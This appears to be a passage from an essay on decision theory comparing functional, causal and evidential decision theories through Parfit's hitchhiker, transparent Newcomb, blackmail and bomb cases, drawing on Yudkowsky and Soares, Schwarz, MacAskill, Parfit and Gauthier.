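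They also set aside the question of how to find out what depends on an algorithm's output. They admit that this is an open problem, but note that people are fairly good at recognising when someone is predicting them and at working out what follows. MacAskill replies that until someone solves this problem, it is unclear what FDT implies even for the examples meant to motivate it, and he calls the theory a promissory note. Schwarz adds that the suppositions may not leave the traveller with coherent probabilities, because she remains certain of the basic truths of arithmetic, some of which imply that her supposition is false.

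A commenter on MacAskill's post who had read a draft replies that other theories have similar problems. Evidential decision theory, for example, runs into trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. The commenter recommends UDT as a clearer statement of the idea. With UDT, a single agent facing a branching series of choices and chance events can choose a policy without supposing anything logically impossible. The desert case fits this description if we treat the driver's reading as a chance event whose odds depend on the agent's policy.

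### Choosing a policy by ordinary causation

Schwarz asks why a functional decision theorist has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is true of some possible agents and false of others. In the desert case, being that kind of agent has ordinary physical effects. The traveller's policy for what to do in town exists before the driver looks at her. It shapes what she expects to do, her expectation shows in her face, and the driver acts on what he sees.

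*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* provides a way to draw this connection. Each ordinary variable in the diagram has a partner that represents the rule producing it. The payment's partner is the traveller's policy. Arrows run from her policy to both the driver's judgement and her payment. Another arrow runs from his judgement to her payment, because she sees whether he has rescued her. His judgement must depend on her policy rather than on the payment itself, because otherwise the diagram would contain a loop in which the payment and the rescue depend on each other.

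A causal decision theorist sets the payment and takes her arrival as given. Suppose that she sets her policy π instead, does not take her arrival as given, and chooses the policy with the highest value of

E(V | do(POLICY = π))

The change in policy now affects the driver's judgement through ordinary causation. The values are therefore the same as under FDT, $989,010 for paying and $10,000 for refusing.

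She has to make both changes. If she sets her policy but takes it as given that she is in town, she still refuses. The 2023 paper separates these changes from FDT's appeal to logic, which produces six theories. It applies them to the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as equivalent to the desert case, and to a prisoner's dilemma between twins. The results carry over as follows, with "updateful" and "updateless" marking whether the chooser takes her observations as given:

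| Theory | What she varies | Takes being in town as given | Pays the driver | Cooperates with her twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Her act, as evidence | Yes | No | Yes |
| CDT | Her act, by physical causation | Yes | No | No |
| Updateful FDT | Her act, with logical links | Yes | No | Yes |
| Updateless EDT | Her policy, as evidence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Updateless CDT | Her policy, by physical causation | No | Yes | No |
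| FDT | Her policy, with logical links | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether the hitchhiker pays the driver depends only on whether she takes being in town as given. Logical links make no difference to whether she pays, because the physical and logical diagrams of the case are the same.

Suppositions about logic do matter for the twins, who share source code but choose separately, like the program and its copy in Soares and Fallenstein's example. The shared code causes both policies, but neither policy causes the other. A twin who chooses her policy by its causal effects therefore treats the other's policy as fixed and defects, just as she would under CDT. Cooperating comes out ahead only if she supposes that the code produces a different policy everywhere it runs, which is a supposition about logic.

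A driver could be in the same position as the other twin. Suppose he never looks at the traveller but telephones her twin and finds out what the twin would do in town. The traveller's policy has no physical influence on the answer, so under updateless CDT she keeps her money, while under FDT she pays. If the driver instead simulates the traveller, her policy may or may not cause what he finds. It does if he scans her brain, but not if she is a computer program and he bought a copy from the manufacturer.

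Ordinary causation is enough to connect a face-reading driver's judgement to the later payment, which avoids FDT's problem of finding the dependencies. Using the method suggested in the 2023 paper, an experimenter could randomly assign policies to travellers and record whom the driver rescues.

But the experimenter would have to assign the policies before the driver looked. A traveller who already has her ride can't do that. A causal decision theorist will point out that changing her policy at the cash machine only lets her keep $1,000. Wapner mentions a comparison with golf that fits both sides. A golfer's follow-through comes after the ball has left the club and can't affect its flight, yet a golfer who knows that she can't follow through won't swing properly. Someone who judges the swing as a whole will include the follow-through. A causal decision theorist will reply that if following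 through hurts, and the golfer finds that she can stop her arm once the ball has gone, she should stop it.

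## Whether doing better shows that paying is rational

Causal and logical decision theorists agree about who gets out of the desert. Suppose that 1,000 travellers who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse each meet a driver who is right 99% of the time. With death counted as 0, the expected results are:

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reach town | 990 | 10 |
| Stay in the desert | 10 | 990 |
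| Average outcome for those who reach town | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average outcome for everyone who met the driver | $989,010 | $10,000 |

A logical decision theorist thinks the last row shows that a rational traveller pays. A causal decision theorist accepts that row but thinks it shows only that it is good to be someone who will pay. She points to the row above it, which shows that among travellers who are in town, those who refuse to pay end up $1,000 richer than those who pay.

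McClennen (1988) described this kind of gain in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, while discussing David Gauthier's work. He wrote that a cooperative person benefits through the opportunities others offer him, not through the choices he then makes. Long before anyone proposed LDT, philosophers were arguing about whether such a gain can make the later choice rational.

### Whether a good disposition makes its acts rational

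Gauthier rejected Parfit's view that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that leads to irrational acts. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defended morality as a rational constraint on pursuing one's own interest. Economists usually identify rationality with pursuing that interest, which seems to leave no room for a constraint. But when everyone pursues their own interest directly, the result is often worse for all of them than some available alternative.

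According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier built on this to argue that it is rational to become disposed to cooperate with people who have the same disposition, because no available alternative gives one as much utility in dealing with them. He also argued that once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), readers were more sceptical of this part of Gauthier's programme than of any other.

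If Gauthier is right, the traveller should pay, and we can show this without mentioning algorithms. Being trustworthy makes her far better off in expectation, so it is a rational disposition to have, and a trustworthy person would pay.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied that Gauthier's view and the Self-interest Theory differ less than they seem to. Both imply that people should make themselves trustworthy if they can. They differ only on whether a trustworthy person acts rationally when she keeps a promise to her own disadvantage.

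Parfit tested Gauthier's view on an example from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threatening him is useless. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts does nothing more to deter the robber. But the act comes from a disposition that it is in the man's interest to have, so Gauthier's view implies that it is rational, which Parfit found hard to believe.

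A logical decision theorist can agree with Parfit here. The robber leaves because of the drug and would do so no matter what happened to the manuscripts, whereas the driver takes the traveller only because he foresees that she will pay. The example therefore counts against the principle that every act that comes from a useful disposition is rational, but not against the claim that paying the driver is rational.

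Parfit's other objection, about timing, does bear on the desert case. Two people are alone on an island, and each can tell what the other is disposed to do. One carries out his threats, hoping to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the second to ignore the threat and die. He later held that this would be rational only if the second still had reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better.

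Parfit then changed the story so that the man's disposition to ignore threats had saved his life some time earlier, and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so even under the revised principle he should keep the coconut and die.

Gauthier could avoid this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is in one's interest to have it. But then his argument would no longer show that paying is rational in the desert case. Being trustworthy helps the traveller while the driver is deciding whether to trust her, but in town she would do better to lose that disposition just long enough to keep the money. Parfit made the same point about any promise that someone could break quickly and in secret.

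Even if a really trustworthy traveller can't bring herself to refuse, that doesn't make paying rational. Parfit thought that a person can do otherwise, in the sense that matters for rationality, when nothing but her own desires and dispositions stops her. Her inability might still excuse her from some criticism.

### Assessing plans instead

McClennen assessed plans. A resolute chooser works out in the desert which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and does so in town. McClennen denied that she acts against her preferences. He held that when she pays, she prefers paying to refusing, although she would still choose the extra $1,000 if she compared the two outcomes apart from her plan. He suggested that some preferences that shift with context are useful and therefore rational, although most writers had treated such preferences as a sign of irrationality.

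Causal decision theorists agree that paying is rational for a traveller who values carrying out her resolution at more than $1,000. They deny only that a traveller without this preference is irrational if she refuses to pay.

Greene raises a different objection, that the resolute chooser must make her resolution in time. Suppose the driver studies the traveller while she is unconscious, and she first hears about the fare when she wakes up in town. She has not resolved to pay, so under McClennen's theory she keeps her money, and a driver who can foresee this leaves her in the desert.

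Greene's own theory, which he calls inceptive maximization, doesn't require a resolution. The traveller should do whatever belongs to the plan that would have had the highest expected utility "at the beginning". This could mean the beginning of her life, but he prefers the beginning of everything, because he thinks it would be arbitrary to treat a prediction made just after her birth differently from one made just before it.

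He goes back so far because there may be several predictors. In his example, a psychologist gives someone $1,000,000 if he foresees that she will turn down $1,000. Earlier, a more generous psychologist gave the same person $1,000,000,000 if that psychologist foresaw that she would accept the $1,000. Turning down the $1,000 is the better plan when judged from a time between the two forecasts, but accepting it is much better when judged from before both. A rule that allowed plans to be judged from any earlier time would therefore give contradictory advice.

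Meacham had described a similar theory, without endorsing it, in which people follow the strategy that looks best by their initial beliefs. Greene considers what happens if these beliefs leave out all the traveller's evidence, including what the date is. If the driver is almost never wrong, planning to pay is then worthwhile only if the probability that he has not yet judged her is greater than the fare divided by $1,000,000. This threshold is one in a thousand for a fare of $1,000 but one half for a fare of $500,000, so a traveller who follows this theory would sometimes plan to refuse, and would be left behind. Greene concludes that she should imagine being at an earlier time, which is different from imagining that she knows less.

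The traveller who wakes up in town separates these views:

| View | What it assesses | She resolved in the desert to pay | She first considers the matter in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit, and CDT | The act, by its consequences | Refuses | Refuses |
| Gauthier's original view | The act, by the disposition behind it | Pays if she is trustworthy | Pays if she is trustworthy |
| McClennen | The plan she has resolved on | Pays | Refuses |
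| Greene | The plan that was best at the beginning | Pays | Pays |
| FDT | The output of her decision algorithm | Pays | Pays |

### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for FDT and consider the argument from utility the most important. Drivers rescue people who follow FDT and leave the others behind, so people who follow it get more of what they want. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. If some other theory were correct, parents might have to hide decision theory textbooks from their children, in case the children adopted the correct theory and did worse.

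In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that FDT's followers do better in every relevant sense. One measure of success is how well someone does in a choice she actually faces. By that measure, refusing to pay leaves the hitchhiker better off once she is in town, just as taking both boxes leaves a chooser better off when she can already see the million. FDT's followers do better if we also count how often each theory's followers get to face such favourable choices. Schwarz agrees that this matters to an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime, but it does not persuade him that the agent's individual choices are rational.

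A reader objected to Schwarz that the situations in which CDT does better are the less likely ones. In the example above, only 10 of the 1,000 refusers ever get their $1,000 advantage. Schwarz replied by suggesting a different test, which compares how theories perform across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. By this test, it doesn't matter how few refusers get the advantage, because how people came to be in town is not part of the problem. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

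Schwarz also answers the example of the daughter by suggesting that her parents could bring her up to follow CDT and to care about other people. If she wants to repay those who help her, she will pay the driver, and he will foresee it. This may well be better advice for parents, but it works by changing what she wants. It doesn't help a selfish traveller get what she already wants, and Schwarz allows that purely selfish people might do better over their lifetimes under FDT.

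Schwarz and Greene also disagree about how often such cases occur. Schwarz thinks that situations like the Newcomb problem with transparent boxes practically never arise. Greene thinks they are common, because parole boards, employers and prospective spouses all reward people based on how they expect those people to act later. He adds that a person can even be her own predictor, and gives the example of a runner who can't face her usual four laps and offers herself a deal of three. If she foresees that she will decide to run the fourth after finishing three, the deal is worthless to her and she stays at home. Most of the people in these examples also have reputations and consciences, though, so their cases are less pure than the hitchhiker's.

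Causal decision theorists traditionally answer the argument from utility by appealing to dominance. One act dominates another if, with the rest of the world held fixed, it is sometimes better and never worse. If the rescue is held fixed, refusing dominates paying. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument restates CDT, because it assumes that we should hold the rescue fixed. If we instead hold fixed how the driver's judgement depends on the traveller's algorithm, refusing makes the traveller much worse off. Because each theory has its own version of dominance, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare theories by the utility people get. But Schwarz's reply shows that there is also more than one way to measure that utility.

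### Whether the driver rewards irrationality

Causal decision theorists have usually said that one-boxers get rich because Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Greene quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, who concluded that in such a setting "irrationality will be richly rewarded". David Lewis wrote that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". By the same reasoning, the driver rescues irrational people, and a rational traveller is merely unlucky to meet him.

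Greene thinks this misdescribes what the predictor responds to. A follower of CDT who expects to feel terrible if she doesn't pay will pay, quite rationally by her own theory, and the driver rescues her. If it were likely that she would irrationally keep the money despite those feelings, he would probably leave her behind. So he sorts people by what they will do, whatever their reasons. (Greene rejects the suggestion that the driver punishes people for being unable to bind themselves on similar grounds. A traveller with enough charm could talk anyone into giving her a lift, but we wouldn't say that drivers punish a lack of charm.)

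This corrects the description but doesn't settle the dispute because, as Greene acknowledges, someone might have independent grounds for thinking that paying is irrational in the standard case. The driver would then be rewarding an irrational act, even though he doesn't care whether it is irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for those independent grounds. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", under which people choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward its followers and punish everyone else, but nobody would conclude that the theory was correct, because it gives terrible advice nearly everywhere else. They say that EDT also has independently bad results, as in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A person who follows EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be bad news about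 her health. They argue that objecting to a new theory such as FDT on the ground that a problem "rewards irrationality" assumes what is in dispute. The comparison with EDT is weaker than they first suggest, because later in the same paper they call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

A causal decision theorist can deny that doing better shows that paying is rational without claiming that the driver rewards irrationality. The driver decides whether to rescue the traveller based on what she is like when he looks at her, and her later choice in town cannot change that. As Lewis said of two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had."

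Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even if people can't choose their decision procedure, they can choose what they do, and that is what the predictor foresees. They also deny that CDT has the better account of control. If the traveller's brain is deterministic, only one act is really possible for her, but CDT still requires her to imagine performing the other. FDT likewise requires her to imagine a function giving a different output from the only one it can give. They think any principled objection to control over the function would also rule out control over the act.

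The causal decision theorist could borrow Parfit's account of ability. The traveller can refuse to pay in the sense that only her own dispositions stop her. But the driver's judgement is in the past, and a change in the traveller's desires at the cash machine wouldn't alter it. The dispute between the two sides is over whether this difference matters to rational choice.

### What counts as a fair problem

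No theory does best in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT. They therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems. They informally define these as problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand.

A driver who rescues only followers of CDT is unfair, because he judges the traveller's theory. A driver who leaves people behind for having taken both boxes last year is also unfair, because he judges their behaviour in a different problem. A driver who hates being paid and rescues only those who would refuse to pay is fair, and a follower of FDT should refuse to pay him. The ordinary driver is also fair, but only if "behaviour" includes what someone would have done, because a refuser he leaves in the desert never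 acts in town. The version of the definition that Schwarz quotes mentions both actual and counterfactual behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't state the idea of a fair problem precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, a follower of FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on what people do, but the problem still seems unfair to Fiona. Others can avoid the punishment by doing the opposite, while she can't because the copy always does what she does. They think it would be better to compare her result with that of a follower of CDT who has to act differently from a copy of himself to avoid punishment. But they have no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, and they aren't sure that a match always exists.

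Schwarz objects to the words "depend only on". If the dependence is evidential, he says, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the chooser can't affect. By that standard the desert case isn't fair either, because the traveller's fate depends on a decision the driver has already made. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT and can't serve as a neutral test.

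This weakens the argument from utility. The argument still shows that selfish people who face accurate predictors of their acts are better off, on average, if they follow FDT. But to conclude that FDT is the correct theory, one also needs a reason to judge theories by these problems, and calling the problems "fair" doesn't yet provide one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they would like a formal criterion, and that they don't know, formally, what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

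### From being bound to acting as if bound

CDT and FDT agree that a traveller who could bind herself to paying before the driver looked at her should do so. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if it is rational to commit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it. In practice, they say, the action is what matters. People who rely on real commitments also need foresight and often have to spend resources, while FDT's followers get the same benefit without either.

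The inference depends on the word "predictably". Once in town, an unbound traveller can pay just as a bound one does, but she cannot then make it the case that the driver foresaw her payment. In a causal decision theorist's view, the bound traveller gained from changing what the driver saw, and the payment was the cost of that change. An unbound traveller who pays bears the same cost when it can no longer gain her anything.

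A logical decision theorist replies that the hitchhiker can't treat her payment as undecided while treating the driver's prediction of it as fixed, since both follow from the same output of her algorithm. That reply is reasonable if we already assess her by that output, but the argument from commitment gives us no reason to stop assessing the act by itself if that is what we do now.

This argument has more force against causal decision theorists who blame the traveller's death on her bad luck in having no way to bind herself. They must then explain why a rational person would need a device to make her do something that she would have benefited from being certain to do. Parfit would answer that being rational doesn't guarantee having the most useful character.

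### Paying not to know

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational person never expects new information to make her worse off. A follower of EDT sometimes does expect this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, for example, that she would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem.

In the desert case, the blindfold would have to keep the traveller from learning whether she had been rescued until she authorised the payment. Under EDT she would then authorise it, as the delirious traveller does. If she can arrange this before the driver looks at her, the blindfold is worth as much to her as a binding commitment, up to $979,010. A follower of FDT has no use for the blindfold because she pays with or without it.

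A follower of CDT has no use for it either, since she refuses to pay whether or not she can see. So in the desert case, this argument favours FDT over EDT but not over CDT.

The argument needs some care even against EDT. Information can harm someone when other people react to her having it. If the driver refused to carry anyone who knew where he lived, any sensible traveller would prefer not to know. A defender of EDT could say that the blindfold is another case of this kind, since the driver reacts to what the traveller would do once informed. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that the harm comes from the traveller's own response to the information, and that she could choose to respond differently.

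### A theory that recommends its own replacement

If a follower of CDT can modify herself to use a different rule in future problems of this kind, she should. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory would endorse its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess (in a 2004 paper) and James Joyce (in a 2015 conversation), accept the result and see nothing wrong with it. On this view, people's verdicts can rationally change over time, as the traveller's verdict on changing her decision rule does once the driver has looked at her.

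Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to use "rational" only for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. They give CDT some credit for revealing its own flaws but do not consider it a strong candidate for the correct theory.

We can't reasonably require a decision theory to endorse itself in every environment. If a driver rescued only followers of CDT, a traveller who followed FDT would have good reason to switch to CDT before meeting him. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable under reflection in fair problems, so this argument also relies on the idea of fairness that they can't yet define.

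Gauthier used a similar argument, and Parfit reports an objection to it by Shelly Kagan. Gauthier assumed the Self-interest Theory, showed that people would benefit from replacing it with his own view, and concluded that his view was true. But if the Self-interest Theory is true, then Gauthier's view, which contradicts it, is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends. Similarly, the fact that CDT recommends a different rule can't directly show that the other rule is correct.

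Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid the objection by using the argument only against CDT. The argument then runs that the correct theory endorses itself, CDT does not, and so CDT isn't correct. This is valid, but Parfit rejected the first premise. He thought that a true theory of rationality could give people good reason to stop believing it. To promise sincerely, for instance, the traveller may have to believe that paying will be rational. That would give her a practical reason to hold the belief, much as a bribe would, but not evidence that it is true.

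The same applies to the daughter and the hidden textbooks. Parents sometimes have reason to be glad that a child believes something false. Yudkowsky and Soares find it implausible that this could be true of a theory of choice, because they judge such a theory by whether following it gets people what they want. If that standard is right, the usefulness of FDT is evidence for FDT in a way that the usefulness of an ordinary belief is not evidence for that belief.

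### Acts, dispositions and policies

Greene argues for that standard directly. He thinks practical rationality is a kind of reliability, so a rational way of deciding is one that, given a person's beliefs, reliably produces what she values. He contrasts this with starting from principles that seem obvious, such as that a choice should be best from the present point of view, and working out the practical results afterwards. People who follow less reliable rules suffer for it, and he predicts that they will tend to adopt the more reliable ones, given enough time and variety of circumstances.

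Schwarz points out that standard decision theory is supported by theorems as well as by intuitions about particular cases. These theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain basic conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility. He asks which of the conditions behind CDT Yudkowsky and Soares reject. They can't answer him by citing how many travellers die, though he can't answer Greene by citing a theorem about preferences either.

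The two sides disagree about what should be judged rational or irrational. Parfit and causal decision theorists judge the act by what it can still bring about. Gauthier judged the disposition first, and then judged the act by the disposition. Logical decision theorists judge the policy or the algorithm's output, and paying in town is simply carrying it out. On the causal view, the $979,010 difference between payers and refusers is a reason to become a payer while the driver can still be influenced. It is a reason to hand over the money in town only if we should be assessing policies rather than acts.

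## Cases where the same reasoning looks wrong

If the traveller pays because paying is part of the policy that got her out of the desert, she should reason the same way whenever someone has acted on a forecast of what she will do. Critics of LDT have described cases in which following it would lead her to throw away money, ruin her life or burn to death.

### Two full boxes

The mildest of these cases is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, fills box B only if she predicts that the chooser, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in box A. The chooser finds both boxes full. The chooser should take both under CDT and EDT, but only box B under FDT.

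Yudkowsky and Soares call this "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and the two cases do match almost item by item:

| The desert | The transparent boxes |
|---|---|
| The driver foresees whether she would pay on reaching town | The predictor foresees whether she would leave the $1,000 on finding both boxes full |
| A rescue worth $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 in box B |
| Being in town | Seeing both boxes full |
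| Handing over $1,000 | Leaving $1,000 in box A |
| Being left behind, with no payment to decide on | Seeing box B empty, with $1,000 still there to take |

Only the last row is a mismatch. To allow for it, let q be the probability that the chooser takes both boxes when she finds box B empty. The expected values are then:

Leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full: $990,000 + $10q

Taking it when both boxes are full: $10,010 + $990q

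(The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".) She has no reason to leave money beside an empty box, so q should be 1. Leaving the $1,000 then comes out ahead by $979,010, the same margin as paying in the desert, and the predictor needs to be no more accurate than the driver.

What FDT recommends when box B is visibly empty depends on what the predictor is predicting. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz has the predictor predict whether someone will take one box, and he assumes that a follower of FDT would do so even if she could see that it was empty. In the version above, the predictor predicts only what someone does when both boxes are full, so a follower of FDT who finds box B empty takes the $1,000.

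### Paying the driver but taking both boxes

Many people would pay the driver, yet Yudkowsky and Soares report that the most common view of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is that one should take both. They suggest two explanations. One is that people vividly picture the money left in the box in Newcomb's problem, but the traveller's death in the desert case. The other is that the desert case has moral overtones, because a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life.

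The moral explanation is plausible, because the case asks readers to ignore gratitude and honesty, and few of us can do that on request. But the explanation doesn't show which of the two intuitions is mistaken. A causal decision theorist can say that people want to pay the driver because they haven't set gratitude aside. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This conclusion also weakens their earlier remark that refusing to pay the driver goes against many people's intuitions.

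A reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* proposed a version with no rescue and no windfall, which Schwarz helped to spell out. Alice pays Fred the $20 she owes him for walking her dog, but later asks for $9 back. She can't make him return it, but she convinces him that she would normally have cheated him out of half his wages, and that she paid in full only because she had worked out that under FDT he should return the $9. Someone who would return it ends up with $11, and someone who would keep it usually gets only $10. If Alice asks only people she has paid in full, Fred should return the money under FDT as long as she predicts correctly more than ten times in eleven.

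Presumably few people think Fred should return the $20, since he earned it. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, because changing the moral background seems to change the intuition. But they need the intuition in favour of paying, and that intuition disappears here. The stakes are also much lower, since Fred gains only a dollar by being the kind of person who returns the money.

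### Blackmail by a good predictor

In Schwarz's first example, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy is thinking of blackmailing him. If he refuses to pay and exposes her, his secret comes out too and both suffer. In a starker version, the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again, so a refusal can't deter anyone.

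A blackmail victim should pay under CDT, but Schwarz says that under FDT she should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. He finds this insane: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits he can't prove it from premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case to argue for their theory, FDT. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret unless her victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost her and the victim $1,000,000 each. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. She would therefore blackmail followers of CDT, who would pay, but not followers of FDT, who would refuse.

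Suppose that she wrongly blackmails 0.09% of those who would refuse. They lose $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for those who pay, so a follower of FDT still refuses. She does so even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. Nor does she wish that she could follow CDT just this once, because people whose algorithm made that exception would receive more letters. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusers would lose $1,100 on average and she would pay. (The paper gives this rate as 0.011%, but refusers would then lose only $110 on average.)

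A reader objected to Schwarz that a follower of FDT will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer makes mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she refuses to pay $1 only when the blackmailer targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and that his objection needs only one such case. His reply seems right, but this case requires far more accuracy than the one in the desert, where a driver who does slightly better than chance is good enough. If the blackmailer with the program had the driver's 99% accuracy, people who pay would lose $990 on average and refusers $10,000, so a follower of FDT would pay.

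The cases differ because the traveller's policy costs her $1,000 when the prediction is right, while the refuser's policy costs her $1,000,000 when the prediction is wrong. The refuser also owes the blackmailer nothing.

Schwarz would protect Donald by giving him a strong sense of pride. If Donald would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than submit, he also refuses under CDT, and Stormy can foresee this. The same reader complained that this blurs the distinction between a person's goals and their strategy for achieving them.

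Paying the driver doesn't commit someone to paying whenever a demand comes with good news. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an honest predictor who sends a homeowner a letter only if either her house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or it has termites and she won't pay. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. Under EDT she pays, because paying would show that the house has no termites. Under both FDT and CDT she refuses. How she would respond to the letter affects whether she receives it, but not whether the house has termites.

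### A choice shared with one's father

In Schwarz's second example, someone is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that she wouldn't exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore recommends that she have children. CDT recommends that she remain childless, because her choice can't affect her father's.

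As an invented example, suppose a happy childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable life with children 40, and never existing 0. Suppose also that if FDT had recommended against children, there is a 70% chance that her father would have had none. Under FDT, remaining childless is then worth 30 (0.3 × 100), which is less than 40. Under CDT, she compares 100 with 40.

Like the traveller in town, she already has the benefit that her policy is supposed to secure. But her father made no prediction about her and asked for nothing in return. Their choices are connected only because they used the same decision rule, as in the prisoner's dilemma between twins. She would also give up her happiness for life, whereas the traveller pays $1,000.

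Readers offered Schwarz several replies. One was that the father can't have faced the same choice, since his existence didn't depend on his decision the way hers depends on her decision. If it did because his own father had also followed FDT, the same question arises about the grandfather, and so on back to some ancestor who had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the case requires only that she have reason to *believe* her father faced the same choice.

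Another reader thought the comparison was unfair to FDT because a follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a miserable one, whereas a follower of FDT chooses between a miserable life and none. This objection is reasonable when comparing how well the two groups do, but it is less convincing as advice to the person choosing, who will still exist if she stays childless.

### The bomb

MacAskill's case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is the most extreme. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice. If the simulation took the right box, the predictor put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The predictor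 left a note saying that she had predicted "Right" and planted the bomb. The chooser is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor.

Under CDT and EDT she should pay the $100. MacAskill argues that under FDT she should take the left-hand box, even though it contains the bomb. If her algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, so the left-hand box would be empty and she would save $100. The arithmetic supports his argument, since a policy of taking the left-hand box has the higher expected value unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

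He thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain what situation she is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest utility.

Several of MacAskill's readers pointed out that paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because the traveller in town is certain that refusing would leave her better off. Anyone who thinks she should pay therefore rejects the principle and can't use it to argue against taking the bomb. MacAskill is consistent about this. He would assess acts and characters separately, each by its own causal consequences, so refusing to pay can be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who pays.

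A commenter named Vaniver objected to Guaranteed Payoffs with a different example. A good predictor offers someone a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't, but the predictor pays out only if he foresees that she would pay when she lost. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor never pays her when she wins.

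MacAskill also leaves it unclear what the simulated chooser sees. As another commenter noted, if the simulation saw an empty left-hand box, it would take that box because it is free. A bomb would then show that the predictor had made a mistake, and an updateless chooser would take the right-hand box, as MacAskill would. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, removes this ambiguity by having the predictor ask what the chooser would do if she saw a bomb. Under FDT, she should then take the left-hand box, even with the bomb in it.

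### Whether anyone ends up facing the bomb

Defenders usually reply that people who would take the bomb almost never face one. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a post from November 2021, accepts that FDT tells the chooser to take the left-hand box and argues that she should. In all but one of a trillion trillion cases, the predictor foresees this choice and she keeps her life and her $100. The post quotes Vaniver, who compared MacAskill's criticism to pointing at the victims of a plane crash and saying "what morons, choosing to get on a plane that would crash!"

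Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, made a similar comparison to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how people get into it, and that we should judge a policy by the probabilities in that account. By this standard, taking the bomb is part of the best policy.

These comparisons overlook that the person facing the bomb still has her choice to make. The passengers chose to fly before they knew about the crash, and the gambler placed her bet before she saw the result. The person facing the bomb is more like a passenger who sees an engine on fire before take-off and can still leave the plane. Buying the ticket may have been sensible, but that gives her no reason to stay on board.

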